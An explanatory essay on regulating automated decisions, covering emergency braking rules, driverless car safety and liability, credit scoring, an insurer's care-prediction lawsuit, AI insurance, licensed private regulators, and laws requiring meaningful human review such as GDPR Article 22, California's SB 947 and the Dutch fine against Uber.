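Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when sensors detect an imminent crash. Carmakers adopted it before the law required it. In 2016, twenty of them promised US regulators that they would make a basic version standard by 2022. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking had about half as many rear-end crashes as the same models without them. Some of that difference could reflect the kind of driver who buys optional safety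 equipment.

In 2021 Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to set a minimum standard. The agency's 2024 rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

Large manufacturers must meet the automatic emergency braking mandate by 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to 1 September 2031 and giving small manufacturers until 2032 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The proposal is open for comment and not yet final. NHTSA notes that almost all new light vehicles already have some form of automatic braking, so the dispute is over how well it must work. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently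 avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

Safety campaigners quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) call the delay unnecessary. They find it odd that the government is also speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. If the 2024 estimate is right and carmakers improve nothing until they have to, a two-year delay would eventually result in about 720 additional deaths. This is an upper estimate, because carmakers will probably improve some models anyway.

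False alarms are also a risk, because a car that brakes for a shadow on a motorway may cause the kind of crash the rule should prevent. NHTSA has asked for data on unexpected braking. Getting better data would justify some delay, but the agency's record suggests that delays can become routine. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), of 22 rules that Congress ordered the agency to issue between 2012 and 2015, it had completed six by 2022, all late. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

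### Which human a driverless car must match

TCAS, train protection and emergency braking intervene when a person has made a mistake or is about to. A driverless car does all the driving, so lawmakers have to decide how well it must drive.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose that over a given distance average drivers injure 100 people, careful and competent drivers injure 60, and a machine injures 80. The machine would fall short of the British standard, even though replacing average drivers with it would prevent 20 injuries.

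The stricter test is easier to defend if the machine would replace professional drivers, or if one software fault could affect every car at once, than if the machine would mostly replace drunk drivers. The government planned to issue permits for small passenger trials from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The United States has no equivalent national test. NHTSA sets standards for vehicles and can order recalls, but manufacturers certify their own compliance and need no federal approval before selling a car. States decide who or what may drive on their roads. California, for example, requires permits from its motor vehicle department for self-driving cars, and separate permission from its utilities commission for those cars to carry paying passengers.

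Suspending a state permit can be faster than a federal recall. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Meanwhile, the federal government has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. People in a car without a pedal could not brake in the ordinary way if the system failed.

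### What the crash data show

The best published evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a 2025 peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

These are large differences, and the researchers adjusted for crashes that human drivers never report to the police. But most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and the miles were on city streets, not motorways. There were also too few miles to show much about deaths alone. About 1.26 Americans die in crashes per 100 million miles driven, so 56.7 million miles of average driving would produce fewer than one death. Even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 240 million miles to show with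 reasonable confidence that its death rate was below that average. Waymo's results are also not evidence about other companies' cars.

NHTSA collects crash reports from all companies that run automated cars on public roads. Its totals include crashes that other drivers caused. The totals come without the miles each company drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

The human baseline in the Waymo paper also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not prove that the taxis meet the British standard. An earlier Waymo simulation came closer to that test. It reconstructed 16 situations from fatal crashes in Arizona in which the simulated car had to react to somebody else's mistake. A model of an unimpaired, always attentive driver avoided 10 of the crashes, and Waymo's system avoided 12. The two-crash difference is weak evidence that Waymo's system is better,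 but the result suggests that much of a machine's advantage over ordinary drivers comes from never being drunk or distracted.

### Who pays when the system drives

In Britain, under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Under a 2024 Act, a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is in control. The company that obtained authorisation becomes responsible for the car's driving. People in the car keep other duties, such as taking over when the system gives them proper warning.

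American victims mostly rely on ordinary state injury law. A company that runs taxis without drivers is an obvious defendant, but liability is harder to assign when a person and a machine share the driving. *Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Florida in April 2019. The driver had switched on Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

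In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the blame for a fatal Model S crash on Tesla and the rest on the driver. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argue that such awards discourage useful innovation and that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the cap would be about $129 million.

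The argument about innovation is weaker for driver assistance than it appears. A company that sells a system needing constant supervision can foresee that some drivers will stop supervising it, and the threat of damages gives the company a reason to monitor drivers' attention. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash and concerned a 2019 car, so it gave manufacturers little timely guidance.

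### What medicine and benefits lack

Speed is the main reason for giving machines priority over people in transport, because there is no time for discussion 35 seconds before a collision. Visible outcomes, shared data and independent investigation let people find out whether that priority is justified.

| Condition | In transport | In medicine | In public benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast decisions | Seconds to avoid a crash | Only in some emergencies | Missing: an agency can wait for a claimant's reply |
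| Observable outcomes | A collision is obvious | Partly missing: a missed disease may take years to appear | Often missing: a wrongly refused claimant can look like any other |
| Shared accident data | Flight recorders and published reports | Patchy: many settlements are secret | Mostly missing: the agency holds the records |
| Investigator separate from the regulator | The BFU and the NTSB | England has had one for health care since 2023; the United States has no national equivalent | Usually missing: ombudsmen and public inquiries do part of the job |

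The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, could criticise ICAO's rules because it had not written them. Its sole task was to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same idea to driverless cars by creating inspectors who investigate incidents without establishing fault.

These conditions help people find faults, but somebody still has to act on what they find. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had flight-recorder data, outside investigators and its own estimate of 15 more crashes, but it left the 737 MAX in service.

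Some medical machines meet the conditions well. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, without waiting for a doctor, and it stores a recording that specialists can check afterwards. Software that reads routine scans doesn't need to act that quickly, so a hospital usually has time for a second opinion. A benefits agency has even less reason to give software priority over its staff. Its legislature could still create an independent investigator with access to the agency's records and the power to publish what it finds. Such an investigator would have exposed Robodebt's averaging error without waiting for a claimant to sue.

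## Leaving the question to buyers, sellers and insurers

Carmakers sold automatic brakes for years before any regulator required them. Where no rule applies, a firm adopts a machine if it expects the machine to earn or save more than it costs. The firm then needs customers and insurers to accept the result, and contracts that allow it. American lenders adopted machines this way decades ago.

### How lenders came to trust a score

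For much of the twentieth century, a loan officer decided who could borrow, relying on an interview, references and a sense of the applicant's character. In 1958 Fair, Isaac, now called FICO, began selling scorecards that used past borrowers' repayment records to assign points for facts about an applicant. No law required lenders to buy them. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, introduced software that assessed whole applications.

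A lender that wants to maximise profit picks its cutoff with a simple rule:

**Lend if chance of default × loss on a default < chance of repayment × profit on a repaid loan**

If a default costs $9,000 and a repaid loan earns $1,000, the lender should accept anyone whose chance of default is below 10%. The lender is then counting one bad loan as equal to nine wrongful refusals, however much a refusal harms the applicant.

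*Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) compared Freddie Mac's software with human underwriters on loans that Freddie Mac had already bought. The humans would have accepted about half and the software nearly nine in ten, yet the loans the software accepted had fewer serious delinquencies. Approvals rose most for lower-income and minority borrowers. Every loan had an outcome, so the comparison avoids the selective labels problem, but the results may not apply to applicants whom lenders had turned away. Freddie Mac also had an interest in the result.

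Credit scoring does not always widen access to loans. In *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013) studied a car-finance company that adopted it. The company's profits rose sharply, but it required larger down payments from the riskiest applicants and lent them less, while lending more to safer ones.

A market tests a machine properly only while the firm that relies on it also bears the losses from its errors. The lenders in these studies had good reason to care whether the score was right, but that reason weakened when lenders began selling their loans to investors. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders could sell a risky mortgage more easily if the borrower's score was at least 620. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) found that poorly documented loans just above that line defaulted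 about 10% to 25% more often than loans just below it, despite their borrowers' slightly better scores. Lenders had probably stopped checking what the score left out, such as whether the borrower's job was secure, once somebody else would bear the loss.

### Rules that left the choice to lenders

Congress regulated the effects of credit decisions but did not choose who should make them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 let consumers dispute mistakes in their files. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress extended in 1976, prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex and race and entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons.

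The regulation under the 1974 Act permits both "judgmental" systems and statistically sound scoring systems. It gives scoring slightly more freedom, because a statistical system may use age as a predictor if it does not count old age against anyone. EU law comes closer to specifying whether a person or a machine should decide, because the EU's highest court held in the SCHUFA case that producing a score can itself be an automated decision.

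Competition alone had not made credit files accurate. A credit bureau's customers are lenders, so a consumer with a faulty file cannot take their business to another bureau. In a 2012 study for Congress, the Federal Trade Commission had about 1,000 people check their reports. One in five found an error that a bureau then corrected, and about one in 20 had an error serious enough that they might have paid more for credit. The right to correct errors is valuable, but it helps only people who check their reports.

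The duty to give reasons also applies to newer software. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they could not avoid it by saying an algorithm was too complex to explain. A lender cannot lawfully use a model to refuse people if it cannot tell which facts led to a refusal.

Federal policy on discrimination has moved the other way. Regulators had long treated a lending practice as unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group without sufficient business justification, even if nobody intended it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and in November the Bureau moved to drop this kind of liability from its lending rules. The change matters especially for scores, because software can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. States can still bring such cases, and in July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay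 Massachusetts $2.5 million over claims that included unfair effects of its AI underwriting model. Lenders in 2026 must still correct errors and give reasons, but federal regulators are less likely to pursue them for unintended discrimination.

### When a health insurer predicts how much care a patient needs

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people. They cover rehabilitation and nursing after a hospital stay, but the insurer can stop paying while the patient is still in care. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how much care a patient would need, based on similar past patients.

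Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter also describes internal documents showing that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimate. If staff followed that target, they could depart from a 20-day estimate by only about five hours.

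Lokken's estate and other members sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, knowing that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so that figure isn't necessarily the program's error rate, though people often quote it as such. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations and maintains that it acted reasonably and lawfully.

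In February 2025 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that federal Medicare rules already govern how insurers decide on coverage, so they preempt state laws requiring reasonable decisions. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on their care. The court could test that promise without applying Medicare's standards. This protection is fragile because an insurer could delete the sentence from next year's policy.

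Medicare patients normally have to finish a four-stage appeal before suing, and none of these plaintiffs had. The judge let them proceed partly because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that reached the late stages so that no case could finish. The alleged conduct resembles how the Australian government cancelled Robodebt debts to end test cases.

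The case is far from a verdict. In March 2026 the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not the source code. The order also cited a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests a link, but the company could have changed its policies or staff incentives at the same time. By September the court had not certified a class, a step that would let the plaintiffs sue for all affected members. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's coverage stopped. A September *Scheduling Order* (2026) invited proposals to extend the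 remaining deadlines.

With Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, California's legislature stopped health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make an individual decision for each member, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) explains. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that state regulators can fine insurers that break the rules on reviewing care. The law affects software that only speeds up approvals much less, which makes sense because patients seldom need protection from a quick approval.

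The law has two weaknesses. First, under the Minnesota court's reasoning, federal law would probably preempt it for Medicare Advantage, so it might not have helped a patient like Lokken even in California, though federal rules do require those plans to consider the patient's own history and doctors' recommendations. Second, a clinician may sign whatever the software suggests. Potter cites a complaint alleging that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, rejected claims in batches at about one a second.

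### Why the market tests one machine better than the other

Lenders and health insurers both use software to predict what will happen to a customer, but wrongful refusals affect their profits differently.

| | Lender using a credit score | Insurer predicting care needs |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes when it should say no | Loses money on a default | Pays for care the patient did not need |
| Says no when it should say yes | Loses the profit on a good loan | Keeps the money unless the patient appeals |
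| What the customer can do at once | Apply to another lender | Appeal, pay privately or go without |
| Who sees the mistake | A rival that lends to the person successfully | The patient and family, often too late |

Medicare Advantage members chose their insurer before they fell ill, and someone in a nursing home with a broken leg cannot shop around for a better algorithm. Members may also not have known that their insurer used one. In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the UnitedHealth plaintiffs argue that members would not have paid the same premiums if they had known about nH Predict. The argument concerns refunds, but it also identifies information that buyers lacked. Disclosure would help them only if it included something they could compare, such as how often each plan's denials are overturned on appeal.

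Few patients appeal when a Medicare Advantage insurer denies a request. Potter reports that these insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. About 2.8 million denials therefore went unchallenged. If only one in five of those was wrong, that would be about 560,000 mistakes that no insurer had to correct.

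Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 patients $10,000 of care each, and 12 of them appeal and win. It pays $120,000 and keeps $880,000. To remove that gain, a regulator would have to charge it about $73,000 for each successful appeal, on top of the cost of care. A smaller charge would work if more patients appealed or if an independent reviewer automatically checked every denial. An insurer may make such mistakes without intending to profit, but it has little financial reason to look for them.

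### Making insurers inspect the machine

Liability insurance can give firms a reason to take care when their customers give them none. For example, the Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866 when boiler explosions were common, inspected the boilers it insured because each explosion it prevented saved it a claim.

The online clinic in the earlier example skips a $6,000 pharmacist check because it owns only $500,000 and an accident would do $1 million of harm. Suppose the law makes it insure the full $1 million. The check prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so an insurer that can verify it can cut the premium by up to that amount, and the clinic will pay for the pharmacist. If the insurer cannot verify the check, the premium is the same with or without it, and the clinic saves $6,000 by skipping it. A richer clinic that used to pay for the check might stop because the insurer now bears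 the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that being insured encourages. An insurer can charge riskier firms more, make them pay part of each claim, monitor them, insist on safety practices, or refuse to pay after gross negligence. It can also fund safety research, which individual firms may neglect because their rivals would benefit too.

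Trout expects insurance to add little where a product harms its buyers or the losses are small, because customers and ordinary liability already give firms reason to be careful. He sees more promise in insuring against rare disasters that harm outsiders. Firms tend to underestimate these risks, may be unable to pay for the damage, or may count on a government rescue. These disasters are also the hardest to price, since insurers have few past claims to go on. Sceptics also point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or rewarded firms for superficial compliance and hiding information.

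Trout concludes that the market will not produce useful insurance for frontier AI on its own. He favours requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes with one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. A single insurer would not have to undercut rivals, and each developer would have a reason to watch the others because it would share their losses. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned. He also rejects a broad mandate covering routine risks, which would leave the insurer less attention for catastrophes.

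Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research. The mutual he proposes would be owned by a handful of developers and might set standards that suit all of them, so somebody outside the industry would need to examine those standards. A regulator would still have to deal with harms too large for any insurer to cover.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

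Many insurers first responded to AI by trying not to cover its risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One removes cover under a general business policy for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which applies to claims connected with almost any use of AI.

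Excluding AI from insurance policies is a crude way to encourage testing. A solvent hospital that loses its cover has more reason to test its software, because it would pay for mistakes itself. A small firm with few assets has no such reason, and its victims may recover nothing. A broadly worded exclusion also applies equally to carefully tested and untested programs, so testing doesn't earn anyone better cover.

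Other insurers began to sell cover specifically for AI. In April 2025 the Canadian company Armilla, with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. For example, it might pay if a chatbot that had answered 95% of questions correctly fell to 85%. The insurer has to measure performance at the start, which many buyers of AI have never done. Munich Re has sold performance guarantees for AI since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published a standard for AI agents in 2025 and links its insurance to audits against that standard.

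These policies mostly protect the business that uses the AI. If a lender's policy pays out when its model approves too many borrowers who default, the insurer will check for defaults and may ignore creditworthy applicants the model rejects.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a market in regulation. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while the industry bodies that have it are not accountable to anyone the public elected.

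Under one proposal, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate or no unjustified discrimination in hiring, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations. It might, for example, use its own AI to continuously sample a bank's decisions. Competition should reward regulators that achieve the outcome at the lowest cost.

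One objection to letting companies choose a private regulator is that they will choose the most lenient. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before 2008, when the banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would hold private regulators accountable for results. A regulator that attracted clients by being lax would miss its target and lose its licence, so regulators could compete on cost and method but not on safety.

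This works when bad results appear quickly. If a private regulator oversees 100 banks' lending models, the government can check millions of decisions within a year. Disasters are too rare for this. Suppose two regulators oversee 100 firms each, and each firm's yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 under the strict regulator and 1 in 500 under the lenient one. Over ten years, the government should expect one disaster under the strict regulator and two under the lenient one, which is far too few to tell them apart. The lenient regulator could win most of the clients long before anyone proved it was worse.

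Taking the choice of regulator away from the companies would help. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this kind of reform with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly selected some factories, assigned auditors to them, paid those auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution. The same reform for AI would give up some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but private regulators could still compete for the licence.

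No jurisdiction appears to have enacted the full scheme for AI, although several have adopted parts of it. Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Cooley (2026). Those auditors check a developer's compliance programme but do not write the rules and are not responsible for outcomes, so they are closer to accountants than to Hadfield and Clark's regulators.

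In early September 2026, California's legislature passed a bill creating a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can test frontier models before release (Albergotti, 2026, *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*). Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom backed the bill, argues that outside experts can update their tests as the technology changes, whereas a test written into a statute cannot keep up (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*).

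The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* only orders a study of the idea. In Congress, a discussion draft from June 2026 would have the federal government license verification organisations and require large developers to hire them for audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Another House bill, the US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also provides for licensed verifiers.

Apart from Virginia's study, these measures concern the most capable AI models. They would not cover a simple program that compares a patient with past patients, although such a program can end someone's care. A legislature could apply private regulation to such programs more easily than to the most capable ones, because an insurer makes thousands of similar decisions and a private regulator could check a random sample of them against patients' records within months.

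## Requiring a human to take part

California's legislature wanted to stop health insurers' software from refusing care, so it required a licensed professional to decide each case. Legislatures choose this solution more often than any other, partly because it lets them avoid both banning the software and approving it. Some supporters believe people are owed a human decision regardless of its accuracy. Others expect a person to catch the software's mistakes, and that expectation can be tested.

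Either aim requires meaningful involvement by a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. Four recent laws are meant to ensure this in different ways.

| Law | Basic rule | What a person does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | No significant decision by a machine alone, with three exceptions | Decides with the machine's help, or steps in afterwards if an exception applies | In force since 2018 |
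| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | A machine may make most significant decisions alone, with safeguards | Steps in if the affected person asks | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers must build high-risk AI so that people can oversee it | Monitors the system and can override or stop it | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 947 | No dismissal or discipline by a machine alone | Corroborates the output before the employer acts on it | Applies from 1 July 2027 |

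### Reading the four texts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a loan online normally counts, while recommending a film does not. A company may still let a machine decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

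Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A British lender no longer needs to meet one of Article 22's three exceptions to refuse loans automatically. It must tell applicants about such decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. The old prohibition now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

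The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". But it lets ministers declare, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of case do or do not meet that test. A minister under pressure to clear a backlog could use this power to count a quick glance as meaningful. The test for the intelligence services is already much weaker. Their decisions fall outside the rules if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, even if nobody does.

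Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI, such as software for recruitment, credit scoring or benefits. Companies that make these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

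Article 14 mostly requires that somebody be able to intervene, not that somebody consider each case. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border authorities. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

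California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, after vetoing a broader workplace bill in October 2025. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer may not use it if that person cannot. The employee must receive written notice and can ask for a description of the personal data used in the decision.

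SB 947's best feature is that it shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. This is fair because only the employer has the records.

The corroboration rule is weaker, because the reviewer may use the same data as the software. Suppose a warehouse scanner loses its connection for an hour and the software reports a packer for idling. A manager who checks the report against the scanner's log will find the same missing hour. Talking to a colleague or counting the packed boxes would reveal the mistake, but the law does not require such checks.

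Legislators also narrowed the bill. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they removed workers' right to sue and dropped "deactivation", the usual term for closing a gig worker's account, from the main provisions. The final law does not restrict the use of software to reject job applicants. Its civil penalty is $500 per violation, although officials who sue an employer can also seek other remedies.

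### Which step counts as the decision

A lender could evade a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "refuse" whenever a score is low. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

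The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Its main reason was that if only the lender's step counted, the lender would have to give an explanation it could not provide, while the agency, which knew how the score worked, would not have to give one. According to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so companies must obey it even if nobody invokes the right.

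The judgment does not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. A regulator can measure how often that happens. If a lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score in effect determines the outcome. If it refuses 60 and can show what distinguished the other 40, its staff are probably exercising some judgement.

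A second case concerned what a person can find out about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, and handing over a complicated formula is not enough. It could tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, for example that they would have passed with one fewer missed payment. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

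That ruling is about the customer, but the same information matters to a human reviewer, because an employee who sees only "high risk" has no basis for disagreeing.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over how it suspended drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

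Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise fares. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, it also suspended accounts for low ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low.

The Dutch authority reasoned that the effect was significant because a driver with no account cannot earn anything through Uber. It found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. CNIL says the violations have stopped.

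Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by October. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations, says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. Uber says 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one ground for deactivation, so it does not show how many drivers the software suspended in all.

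PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, while the legal maximum is 4%. A penalty on that scale gives a large company a reason to pay for reviewers. Under SB 947, by contrast, the basic civil penalty for 126 unlawful dismissals, counted as one violation each, would be $63,000, which is less than many companies would spend on one reviewer's salary.

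The fine is less helpful to a company that has reviewers and wants to know whether they do enough, because the authority found that nobody had been involved. A Dutch appeal court came closer to that question in 2023. Uber said staff had looked at some drivers' cases before dismissing the drivers for fraud, but the court considered the staff's role little more than symbolic. The question may come up again in the present appeal if Uber can prove that people reviewed the permanent deactivations.

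### When a click is not involvement

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has gone furthest in defining what counts as a real human reviewer. Under its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer must review the decision before it takes effect, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant facts into account. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Designing the software, entering the data or checking a sample of other decisions does not make a decision a human one.

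In the third phase of Utah's prescription pilot, a physician reviews 5–10% of renewals each month. Under the British definition, the renewals would still be automated decisions, though the pilot may be safe.

The ICO has also compared employers' descriptions of their hiring with what they did. Most told it that their software only supported decisions, because a manager chose who went through to the next stage. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes one employer whose software marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but looked properly at the greens and at some of the ambers, and glanced at the reds before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the software alone had rejected the red candidates, even though a person had clicked the button.

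The same hiring round can therefore include both human and automated decisions, and the candidates who most need a human reviewer are the least likely to get one. The ICO tells employers either to review every candidate properly or to accept that the software is deciding and provide the legal safeguards. This guidance was still a draft in mid-November 2026.

Survey results look more encouraging. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output and 67% said they checked it significantly. The manager in the ICO's example could truthfully have reported checking the output.

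### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The amendment would have turned the individual right into a list of conditions under which a company may make decisions automatically. It would also have made clear that a company could do so even where a person could have made the decision.

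National governments resisted the change, and their first compromise left it out, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The second, according to an April note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but adds a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the law. Under the recital, a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if it could make the decision another way.

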